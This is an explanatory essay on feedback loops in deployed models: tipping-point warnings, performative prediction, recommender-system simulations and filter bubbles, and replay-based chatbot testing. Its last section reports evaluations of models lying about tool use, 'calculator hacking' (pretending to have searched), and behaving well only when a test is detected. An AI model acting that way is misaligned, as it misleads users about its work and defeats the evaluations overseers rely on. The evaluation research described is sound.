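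These signals estimate the linear recovery rate, so they share its limitations. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* lists three assumptions behind them: the system rests at a fixed point, the slowing is visible in whatever is measured, and the state ends because it loses stability, not because noise carries the system out. Researchers have documented cases where each assumption fails.

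If $a$ stays at 0.05 until noise causes the escape, no trend precedes it. Even when $a$ is falling, noise may cause the escape before anyone has enough data to detect the trend. In the cubic example, the recovery rate falls by only a fifth between $a=0.05$ and $a=0.04$, but the average time to escape drops from about 7,500 to under 2,000. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) describes this as a race against the clock and shows that the usual signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point.

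Modelers can also miss the warning signs of tipping by measuring the wrong part of a system. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) studies two coupled systems, where tipping in the first can trigger tipping in the second, and finds cases in which only the first gives a usable warning.

False alarms occur too. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that variance and correlation can both rise in a purely linear system, which has no tipping point, if the noise changes over time. On a platform, a long-running news story might change the noise by keeping users agitated for weeks. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that, in the field, the method gave beekeepers no useful notice that a colony would collapse.

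### Performative prediction and the contraction condition

Retraining raises the same question of stability, but in steps instead of continuous time. Perdomo and colleagues describe it with a distribution map $\mathcal D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data after a developer deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining a model with parameters $\theta_t$ sets $\theta_{t+1}$ to the parameters with the lowest average loss (a measure of prediction error) on data from $\mathcal D(\theta_t)$. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its deployment returns the same model.

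In one of their examples, people have a feature $X$ of either 1 or −1, and an outcome occurs with probability $\tfrac12+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)X$. The model predicts this probability as $\tfrac12+\theta X$, so $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly predictions influence outcomes. With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, repeated retraining from $\theta=0$ gives $\theta$ values of 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, converging to 0.25. The stable model predicts a 75 percent chance of the outcome for people with $X=1$, which matches the actual rate.

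But a stable model need not have the lowest error. In this example, $\theta=1/3$ has a lower error than the stable model. It predicts 83 percent for people with $X=1$, which raises their actual rate to only 77 percent, but a rate further from one half is easier to predict. A developer who minimises error with feedback included could therefore end up with a model that overstates its predictions because doing so makes people's outcomes easier to predict.

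The main theorem gives conditions under which retraining converges. It requires the distribution map to be $\varepsilon$-sensitive, meaning that a change in the parameters moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much. The distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one into the other. The loss must also curve upward everywhere at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and its gradient must change at a rate of at most $\beta$ when the data or the parameters change. Retraining any two models then multiplies the distance between them by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction and converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

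The contraction condition is much stronger than linear stability, because its bound has to hold everywhere. Suppose each round of retraining changes a model's single parameter $x$ by $x(1-x)(x-a)$, with $a=0.3$. Near 0, retraining multiplies small errors by 0.7, so a developer who tests only small changes would expect the model to return to 0. Further away, the factor rises to 1.26, which violates the contraction condition. Any model that starts between 0.3 and 1 converges to 1.

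Retraining may still converge when the condition fails. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), failure means only that convergence is no longer guaranteed. In a credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues also tried a form of retraining that takes one small step per round. It converged when $\varepsilon$ was small, even though none of their settings met the theoretical condition for that method. A developer who treated that condition as a safety limit would have raised a false alarm in those cases.

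### What a linear user response builds in

That credit simulator is also a good example of a common shortcut. It starts from 18,357 records with ten features, three of which applicants can change: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real-estate loans. Applicants want a low predicted risk of default, and changing a feature costs them an amount that grows with the square of the change. Their best response is then

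$$x'=x-\varepsilon\theta,$$

where $\theta$ contains the model's weights on those three features.

This formula assumes that everyone changes by the same amount, including applicants who are certain to get a loan and those who have no chance. Doubling a weight doubles the change, so an applicant can close more credit lines than they have. The changes also don't affect whether anyone repays, so the simulator cannot show a model leading people to manage their debts better.

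The framework also requires that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, so users who went through a bad model react to its replacement exactly as newcomers would. This assumption rules out hysteresis among users, however long the simulation runs.

A straight line also cannot represent a decision with a cutoff. In a simple example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and no single model is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes how schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. A linear response fitted to students well away from the cutoff would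 miss this jump.

### Chaos when several models retrain

A feedback loop can be nonlinear even when users respond linearly, because the training rule can make it so. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several firms that predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price that their own trades move. The outcome responds linearly to each firm's model with strength $\lambda_i$, and the sum $L=\sum_i\lambda_i$ is the firms' collective influence. After each round, every firm updates its model with exponentiated gradient descent, a standard learning algorithm.

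In their simulated example a model has two features, and $p$ is the weight on the first. If all firms start from the same model and use a learning rate of 0.05, the update is

$$p_{t+1}=\frac{p_t}{p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{(1+L)(p_t-0.7)}}.$$

The stable weight is 0.7. Near it, each round multiplies a small error by $1-0.21(1+L)$. A single firm with an influence of 1 has a factor of 0.58, so it converges quickly. Eight such firms still converge if they start close to 0.7. With nine, the factor is −1.1, so each correction overshoots by more than the last.

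At $L=14$ the factor is −2.15, and the run that Piliouras and Yu start at 0.2 is chaotic. The weight goes from 0.20 to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and never settles. A linearized simulator would correctly show that 0.7 is unstable, but it would predict ever larger swings, even though the weight must stay between 0 and 1. It also could not distinguish chaos from a regular cycle, which would be predictable.

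Piliouras and Yu prove that, with two features and under mild conditions on the data, chaos occurs at any fixed learning rate if collective influence is large enough. They also prove that sufficiently slow learning restores convergence. With $L=14$ in this example, the learning rate has to be below about 0.032 for the stable weight to attract nearby models. No firm could discover the problem by testing only its own model, because each of the 14 models would pass alone even though the market would be chaotic.

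Whether retraining converges depends on which firms influence which, as well as on the total influence. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) collects these influences in a matrix whose entry $\Gamma_{ij}$ bounds how far a change in firm $j$'s model can move firm $i$'s best response. Full retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which it amplifies changes in the long run, is below 1. Many weak influences can together push the radius above 1. For example, if each of fourteen firms influences every firm, including itself, with a strength of 0.1, the spectral radius is 1.4.

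An earlier condition for convergence, which combines all the influences into a single number, can fail even when retraining converges. If 100 firms stand in a ring and each influences only the next one with a strength of 0.5, that number is 5, so the condition doesn't guarantee convergence. But the spectral radius is 0.5, so retraining converges. For spectral radii above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases where losses keep growing for a long time under any learning method in which each firm relies on local information. They do not show that this happens in every system with a spectral radius above 1.

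### Stability under strong feedback

Until recently, most convergence results covered only weak and smooth feedback. Farina and Perdomo remove that restriction by letting the developer choose at random among the models that any "no-regret" learning algorithm produces over time. An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss comes to match that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The mixture of these models becomes stable however people respond, in the sense that no single model would have better predicted the data that results from deploying the mixture.

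In the alternating example, suppose the developer predicts 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The first prediction leads to an outcome of 1 and the second to an outcome of 0, so the average squared error is 0.2601. The best fixed prediction for that data is 0.5, with an error of 0.25. The gap between these errors shrinks as the two predictions move closer together. The mixture is almost stable, yet every prediction is off by about one half. Stability here means only that retraining has nothing left to improve, so a stable mixture can still be inaccurate or bad for users.

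Real deployments are also slow. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, suggest that a large platform might manage a few dozen a year. They reduce the number required to roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted error. This is close to the worst-case minimum when high accuracy is required, but it still grows with $d$, so even a model with a few hundred parameters could need years of deployments.

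Hardt takes a different approach and asks what retraining converges to. Suppose the average outcome is $\alpha f^*+\beta f_t$, where $f^*$ is a stable signal such as the quality of a video, $f_t$ is the current prediction, and $\beta$ is now the strength of feedback. If $\beta$ is above 1, plain retraining usually diverges. Adding a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions changes the update to

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

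When $\beta$ is positive, this converges if $\delta>\beta-1$, and the limit is proportional to $f^*$. For example, with $\beta=3$ and $\delta=6$, each round shrinks the remaining distance to the limit to 43 percent of its previous value. The predictions end up too small or too large, but they still rank videos by quality, even though feedback is three times as strong as the prediction itself. A developer could also calculate $\beta$ from three consecutive models, and so estimate the strength of feedback without waiting for convergence.

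This suggests that strong feedback doesn't always hide the truth. But the ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose two videos have stable signals of 1 and 0.8 and feedback strengths of 1 and 3. With $\delta=6$, their predictions converge to 0.17 and 0.20, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's analysis covers such differences and some nonlinear responses, but it requires the best new prediction to be a linear function of the old one plus a constant, which rules out lock-in by assumption.

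### Short horizons

Stopping a simulation early causes the same error as linearizing it. Any smooth path looks like a straight line over a short enough period, and the developer has to guess how it continues. In the cubic equation with $a=0.3$, a run that starts at 0.31 reaches only 0.33 after five time units, while one that starts at 0.29 falls to 0.27. Both look nearly stationary at that point, but by time 19 the first has reached 0.9 and the second is falling toward 0.

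Short runs also miss rare escapes. With $a=0.05$ and the noise used earlier, a run of 100 time units has about a 1.3 percent chance of tipping, but a system that runs long enough will almost certainly tip. Counting escapes across many short simulations can reveal this long-run risk, but only if conditions stay constant and each simulation starts in a state typical of long operation.

D'Amour and colleagues made a similar argument in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). They simulated lending and other decisions over many rounds because single-round analyses gave an incomplete picture of long-term effects. For example, a lending rule might look fair at first, but if it approves many people who then default, their credit scores fall and they find it harder to borrow later.

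The length of a simulation can change which option looks better. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates replacing a platform's curated feed with a chronological one. Engagement falls by 1.5 retweets per user on average but rises in about a third of the months, so a one-month simulation could easily show the opposite of the average effect.

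### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A field experiment on X shows that assuming effects are reversible can be misleading. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

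Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The share who considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6 to 25.2 percent. If the effect were linear and did not depend on past exposure, switching the algorithm off would have moved the index by about −0.12. The measured change was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not change significantly in either direction.

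A plausible explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people follow. Users who switched it on began to follow more conservative political activists. In the chronological feeds that these users saw, or would have seen, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of 60 percent. Going back to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored their original feed.

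This is good evidence that exposure has effects that persist after it ends, but it does not fully establish hysteresis in political views. The experiment tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off in different people, and nobody had it switched on and then off again. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that unobserved differences may contribute, such as a stronger desire for control among people who choose a chronological feed. Seven weeks may also be too short for views to drift back, especially after years of algorithmic exposure.

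Even if views did show hysteresis, that would not imply a tipping point. If users readily follow new accounts but rarely unfollow them, that is enough to make a change persist, without any threshold or second stable state. A simulator could reproduce this by storing the list of followed accounts as part of each user's state and updating it as the feed changes.

An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and detected no effect on political attitudes. In a simulator with a linear response and no memory, that result would imply that introducing the algorithm had no effect either. The X experiment makes this inference unsafe, because switching the algorithm off appeared to do nothing there too, even though switching it on had an effect.

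## Why recommender-system simulations contradict each other

Simulations of recommender systems can produce conflicting results even when they track individual users, include randomness and run for many rounds. The best-known conflict is over filter bubbles, Eli Pariser's 2011 term for personalisation that cuts people off from content unlike what they already prefer. A related worry is homogenisation, where users become more alike. Four simulations from 2017 to 2020 seem to contradict each other on both.

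### Four simulations of filter bubbles

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, conclude that retraining a recommender on behaviour it has influenced makes users more alike without serving them better. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, which uses film ratings, also attributes the problem to the recommender. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, attribute it to users, whose interests become extreme, and find that the recommender changes only how fast this happens. In Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar's *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), users narrow their consumption on their own and the recommender broadens it.

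| Simulation | How users choose | What recommends | What the simulation measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | By fixed preferences and position in the list | Four standard algorithms, plus random and ideal lists | Overlap between the items that two users consume |
| *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* | By position in the list alone | Three standard algorithms | Change in each user's mix of genres, and the gap between men and women |
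| Jiang and colleagues | By interest, which clicks then change | Five algorithms, one of them random | Distance of one user's interests from where they started |
| Aridor and colleagues | By expected enjoyment, with a penalty for risk | A system that knows how much people in general value each item | Distance between the items one user consumes, and overlap between users |

In the model of Chaney and colleagues, users already know about 98 percent of an item's value to them, so the recommender adds little new information and influences their choices through the order of the items instead. A user multiplies the known value of the item in position $n$ by $n^{-0.8}$ and picks the item with the highest result, so the tenth item has to be worth 6.3 times as much as the first to be chosen over it. Users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity when the algorithms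 trained only once, but they kept growing more alike when the algorithms retrained every round.

The film simulation starts from a million ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens and runs for 20 rounds. Users accept recommendations according to rank, regardless of their tastes, so their profiles fill up with the algorithm's recommendations and drift toward whatever it favours. Women supplied only a quarter of the original ratings, and their profiles drifted further than men's. According to the paper, the simulation changes the system's record of people's tastes, not the tastes themselves.

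Jiang and colleagues model a single user who has an interest $\mu$ in each item and clicks on it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. A click adds a small step $\delta$ to $\mu$, and ignoring the item subtracts $\delta$. If $\delta$ is positive, an interest above zero tends to rise and one below zero tends to fall. Even random recommendations then push interests toward extremes, although much more slowly than recommending the user's favourites does.

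Aridor and colleagues place 200 items around a circle, and each user consumes 20 of them. Enjoying one item raises the user's expectations of the items next to it, so the user stays nearby. A user who is risk-averse enough may stay even after a disappointment, because the nearby items are familiar. The recommender gives all users much the same reason to try distant parts of the circle.

### Diversity within and between users

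Suppose one listener plays only jazz and another only metal. A recommender then leads both to play the same playlist, half jazz and half metal. Each listener now hears a wider range of music, but both hear the same music. A researcher who followed either listener over time would report more diversity, while one who compared the two listeners would report less.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) separates the two effects by placing every item on a numerical genre scale. Diversity between users is the variance of their average genres. Diversity within users is the variance of each user's consumption, averaged over users. If everyone consumes the same number of items, the two add up to the variance of everything consumed. With jazz at −1 and metal at +1, the playlist lowers diversity between the listeners from 1 to 0 and raises diversity within them from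 0 to 1, while the total stays at 1.

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and found that recommendations based on past consumption sharply reduced diversity between users but barely changed the diversity of each user's consumption. Aridor and colleagues' recommender instead broadened each user's range. The results seem to conflict because the recommenders use different information. When Anwar and colleagues told users the true quality of every item, which is close to what Aridor's recommender does, individual consumption broadened in their simulation too. Consumption counts favour mainstream genres because more users prefer them, so a system that learns from counts pushes everyone toward those genres.

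The average change within users was small because two larger changes offset each other. Users with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range than they would have without recommendations, and users with niche tastes consumed a wider one.

Results also depend on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues and the film simulation compare users with their own past, while Aridor and colleagues compare them with the same users without recommendations. If people's consumption narrows even without recommendations, the first comparison can make a recommender seem to cause narrowing that it slowed.

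Some of the contradiction disappears when the simulations are compared on similar measures. Winecoff and colleagues point out that Aridor's paper also reports the overlap between users, much as Chaney's does, and that both find more overlap with recommendations. They still warn against merging the results, because the two simulations also differ in their items, users and recommenders.

None of these measures shows by itself whether users are worse off. Without recommendations, the risk-neutral users in Aridor's simulation tended to enjoy their items less when their consumption was more diverse, because they moved on to dissimilar items after a bad experience and stayed with similar ones after a good one.

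### How one line of code reversed a result

Winecoff and colleagues also rebuilt Chaney's simulation. They needed months of trial and error to reproduce its core findings and those of one other simulation, even though both papers describe their methods in detail. While doing so, they accidentally made a small change.

Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the most similar other user, measure how much the two users' consumption overlaps, and subtract the overlap the pair would have with ideal recommendations. They choose the pairs using the algorithm's current estimates of users' preferences. Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed that the pairs should come from users' true preferences, which never change. The two versions differ by one line of code out of hundreds.

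Over 400 trials, with Chaney's pairing, every algorithm appeared to homogenize users more than the ideal recommender did. With pairs based on true preferences, two of the main algorithms, matrix factorization and content filtering, homogenized users less than the ideal recommender did.

Suppose Anna and Ben love jazz, while Carla and Dev love metal. An ideal recommender gives Anna and Ben the same jazz playlist, and Carla and Dev the same metal playlist. A flawed recommender wrongly classifies Anna and Carla as similar, and Ben and Dev as similar. It gives each of these pairs its own mixed playlist, and the two playlists have no songs in common.

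| Pairs compared | Overlap with the algorithm | Overlap with the ideal | Apparent homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna–Carla and Ben–Dev (algorithm's estimates) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Anna–Ben and Carla–Dev (true preferences) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All six possible pairs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The algorithm's own pairs are people it treats alike, so a high overlap is partly built in. Chaney's code also picks new pairs after every retraining, which keeps selecting for that overlap. True pairs are people who ought to get similar recommendations, so the overlap falls whenever the algorithm misses their similarity. The algorithm's own pairs are useful for testing whether it treats different people alike, and true pairs for testing whether it treats similar people alike.

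Chaney and colleagues also report results for random pairs of users, which, unlike the other two pairings, measure whether the whole population is becoming more alike. By that measure, every algorithm except the random one homogenized users more than the ideal did, and recommending the most popular items homogenized them most. This broader finding doesn't depend on the disputed line.

The same research group built a shared simulation package, partly to make such differences easier to spot. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 15 simulations of recommendation and online information and found that 12 used software written independently for each study. Five were about filter bubbles, and each defined the term differently.

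### Opposite results in one simulated shop

Two algorithms can also give opposite results in the same simulator on the same measure. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* starts from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and retrains each recommender monthly for two simulated years. The adoption rate is the probability that a customer picks a recommended item instead of choosing independently.

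As adoption rose from 0 to 100 percent, the overlap between customers' purchases increased by up to 110 percent with the LightGCN algorithm, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items. With the NeuMF algorithm, the overlap fell by as much as 33 percent. A developer who tested only one of them could easily mistake its effect for that of recommender systems in general.

Each customer's purchases appeared to become more diverse under every algorithm, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally over the items a customer buys and approaches 1 when one item dominates. The coefficient fell by 11 percent (LightGCN) to 35 percent (NeuMF). Diversity across the whole shop mostly declined, by up to 28 percent, although with NeuMF it returned to near its original level at full adoption. Purchases hardly changed among the customers who bought least.

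However, this Gini coefficient covers only what the customer has bought, so it measures how evenly purchases are distributed, not how many different things were bought. Someone who makes 10 purchases in each of two categories scores 0. Someone who makes 11 purchases in one category and one in each of nine others scores 0.45, which counts as less diverse despite covering five times as many categories. According to the paper, the apparent gain consists mainly of repeated purchases of a few popular items.

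*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by largely the same team, calls the individual gain illusory. It adds listening histories from the music service Last.fm and follows users over time at a fixed adoption rate. Individual diversity falls with every algorithm. This is compatible with the earlier result, because adoption mainly affects the starting level of diversity. But it does not prove that recommendations cause the fall, since Aridor's users narrow their consumption even without recommendations. The fall would have to be steeper than in a run with zero adoption to show that recommendations contribute to it.

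Some evidence from real customers supports the comparison between adoption rates. The 2025 paper cites controlled experiments by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer, in which recommendations based on other customers' behaviour also increased individual diversity and reduced collective diversity.

### Bots that follow every recommendation

Researchers have often audited YouTube with bots that watch whatever it recommends. Several of these audits found that the recommendations became increasingly partisan or conspiratorial. Yet studies of real browsing logs found that people mostly reach extreme videos by other routes, such as subscriptions and links from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) names this mismatch and offers a simple model that reproduces both findings.

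Horta Ribeiro and colleagues model 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. The extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and very little to the rest. The system finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to a given user's and recommends 20 items that they consumed. After filling the system with ordinary users' choices, the researchers add a new user who has consumed one item and let this user choose in one of two ways.

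If the new user picks recommendations at random, as an audit bot might, extreme items become more common wherever the user starts. After one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations grows from about 13 to 17 percent in 20 steps, though far-right items make up only 12.5 percent of the catalogue. A bot accepts niche items that most people would skip. Each one makes the bot's history look more like those of the niche's fans, so more of its recommendations come from them.

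If the new user instead chooses items in proportion to how much they value each one, the drift disappears. Users who start in the centre rarely see or pick extreme items. Even those who start on the far right consume no more far-right items than they would if they chose freely from the whole catalogue. Compared with free choice, the recommender reduces the consumption of extreme content.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters, so they compare their model to an existence proof. The model shows that the bot audits and the browsing logs can both be right. The effect does not depend on politics and would be the same for videos about Japanese carpentry. But users' preferences are fixed in the model, so it cannot test whether years of recommendations would radicalise anyone.

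*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) makes audits more realistic by giving each bot the viewing history of a real person from a panel of 87,988 people. The bot then follows recommendations, while the person's record shows what they chose to watch next. On average, the bots watched less partisan content than the people did, and the difference was larger for people who watched a lot of partisan content. After a burst of highly partisan videos, people also watched more partisan content than their bots did.

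This is good evidence that heavy viewers keep watching partisan videos more because of their own choices than because of the current recommendations. It doesn't rule out a slower loop, because past recommendations may have helped form the preferences behind those choices. The bot starts with a person's existing history, so we can't use it to learn what that person would have liked after years without the algorithm.

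Short experiments on people can also miss slow feedback loops. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, with their largest step, $\delta=0.01$, a user who starts out clicking on an item 62 percent of the time typically clicks about 63 percent of the time after 20 exposures, a change that most experiments would miss. After about 330 exposures, the click rate reaches 90 percent. Finding no effect after an afternoon of videos would therefore be weak evidence against such a loop, and even the seven-week X feed experiment could miss one that takes years. However, a slower loop would also give people more time to change their minds for other reasons, which the model leaves out.

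### Loops that limit themselves

Simulated feedback loops often grow to an extreme because the simulation includes nothing to counteract them. Real users get bored, look elsewhere or feel they have seen enough, and any of these could stop a loop earlier.

The simulator of Jiang and colleagues already contains such a brake, although they do not describe it as one. They draw each item's $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so it is negative for about half of the items. For those items, a click lowers interest and ignoring the item raises it, so interest tends to return to zero and the user clicks about half the time. Jiang and colleagues say that interest goes to an extreme for every item, but under their update rule this happens only when $\delta$ is positive. Nobody has measured $\delta$ in real users, so we don't know whether their interest would go to an extreme or correct itself.

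Jiang and colleagues discuss another limit on runaway interest, a growing catalogue. A user's interest in an item can run away only if the user keeps seeing it, and new items can displace old ones. In their simulations, an algorithm that always tries new items first stopped the runaway even when the catalogue's growth was slowing. Another algorithm, which explores less, needed steady growth to do so. This protection is weaker if an "item" is a whole category, as their model allows. For example, a news app adds stories every day, but many are about the same few political disputes.

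A mechanism meant to limit drift must also act on the part of the system that is drifting. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) includes boredom in one of its simulated environments. Each recommendation increases the user's liking for its topic and reduces their liking for all others. If a topic comes up too often within a short time, the user rates it lower for a while. But their underlying liking for it keeps growing regardless of the rating, so boredom does not stop preferences from changing.

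One recommender gives everyone the items with the highest average ratings. It did no better than random recommendations when users' preferences were fixed, but its ratings improved steadily when preferences could change. Average liking started near 3 out of 5 for every topic, and by the end two topics were above 4.5. The recommender had learned nothing about individual users. Its ratings rose because users' preferences had shifted toward what it recommended, which a developer looking only at ratings would mistake for an improvement in the product.

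### Is failure in simulation stronger evidence than success?

Krauth and colleagues tested eleven recommenders across six simulated environments. They argue that failure in simulation is strong evidence that a recommender won't work in the real world, but that success in simulation does not show that it will. They compare a recommender that fails in simulation to a learning algorithm that cannot fit a toy problem.

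Failing a simulator is strong evidence that a system is bad if the simulator is easier than reality, so that nearly every good system passes. Suppose half of all candidate systems are bad, and a simulator fails 30 percent of the bad ones and 2 percent of the good ones. A system that fails then has a 94 percent chance of being bad, while one that passes still has a 42 percent chance. But if the simulator also fails 20 percent of good systems, a failure raises the chance that a system is bad only from 50 to 60 percent.

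Krauth's own results show that a useful system can fail in a simulator. When preferences were fixed, recommending top-rated items did no better than chance because the programmers had made all topics equally popular on average. Popularity is uneven in real shops. In the Amazon data behind the 2025 framework, a list of the ten most popular categories included at least one that the customer bought from in 54 percent of cases. Failure in a simulator is therefore strong evidence against a system only if the simulator contains whatever the system needs to work.

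The argument also applies only to whether a recommender performs well, not to whether it is harmful. A simulation in which a recommender drives users to extremes is evidence of harm only if a safe recommender would not do the same in that simulation. If every $\delta$ in Jiang's model were positive, even random recommendations would eventually produce extreme interests, so every recommender that kept showing the same items would appear harmful.

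## Replayed conversations and simulated users in chatbot testing

Chatbot developers simulate deployment in two main ways. They can replay real conversations and let a new model write the next reply, or they can have a language model play the user for a whole conversation. Replay uses real people's words but stops before anyone reacts to the new model's reply. A simulated user reacts, but not necessarily as a person would.

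### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This part is the prefix.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
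4. Have a language model grade the replies, with a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The replay study tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It compared replay mainly with "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where both methods gave a forecast and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and challenging prompts in 7 (54 percent). When smaller changes were included, replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16. The results that include smaller changes are more relevant before a launch, because a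 developer doesn't yet know which changes will be large.

The rate itself is harder to forecast. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on the average score the researchers chose in advance. Many rates had barely changed, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8. For example, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, and replay had forecast 198.

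The largest error was on calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast. The replay forecast implied that the problem would nearly disappear, but it tripled. Replay can still reveal that a problem exists even when its forecast of how common the problem will be is badly wrong. The automatic search in step 3 would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

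OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which excludes very rare failures.

One clear advantage of replay over handwritten tests is that models seldom recognise it as a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 percent of replayed ones, and nearly all of the traditional evaluations. Replay is therefore more likely to expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

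### Environment error and prefix error

A replay forecast can go wrong because the simulator runs the model differently from the real product, which is environment error. It can also go wrong because conversations change after release, which is prefix error. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own deployment. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate. Then

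$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{prefix error}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment error}}.$$

Prefix error never exceeded a factor of about 2.5, so the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking must include an environment error of at least about eightfold. The researchers suspect the cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

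Environment error is harder to avoid when the model acts as an agent, because its tools read and change things outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a judge model was given a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. With a basic tool simulator, the judge was wrong 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the judge was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing.

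OpenAI still uses such simulations. In one with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another of its models. Such a comparison is probably more reliable than a forecast of either model's rate, because errors that affect both models equally cancel out.

The prefix error also gives a rough measure of early feedback. Prefixes from GPT-5.4's own deployment include its earlier replies and people's reactions to them, unlike those from GPT-5.2's deployment. If GPT-5.4 had quickly and greatly changed its conversations, the two sets should have produced very different rates. They didn't, which is some evidence that feedback was modest at first. But the real conversations came from the second and third weeks after release, and the two models were probably similar enough that users had little to adapt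 to.

### What a single reply leaves out

In a replayed conversation, every earlier reply comes from the old model. Suppose the old model never encourages risky plans. The new model encourages them in 2 percent of its replies until it first does so in a conversation, and in half of its replies after that. Replay would measure 2 percent at every point, because the earlier replies never contain any encouragement. In deployment, the rate would reach 10 percent by the tenth reply. This assumes that users don't react. A user who grows more enthusiastic about the plan could push the rate higher.

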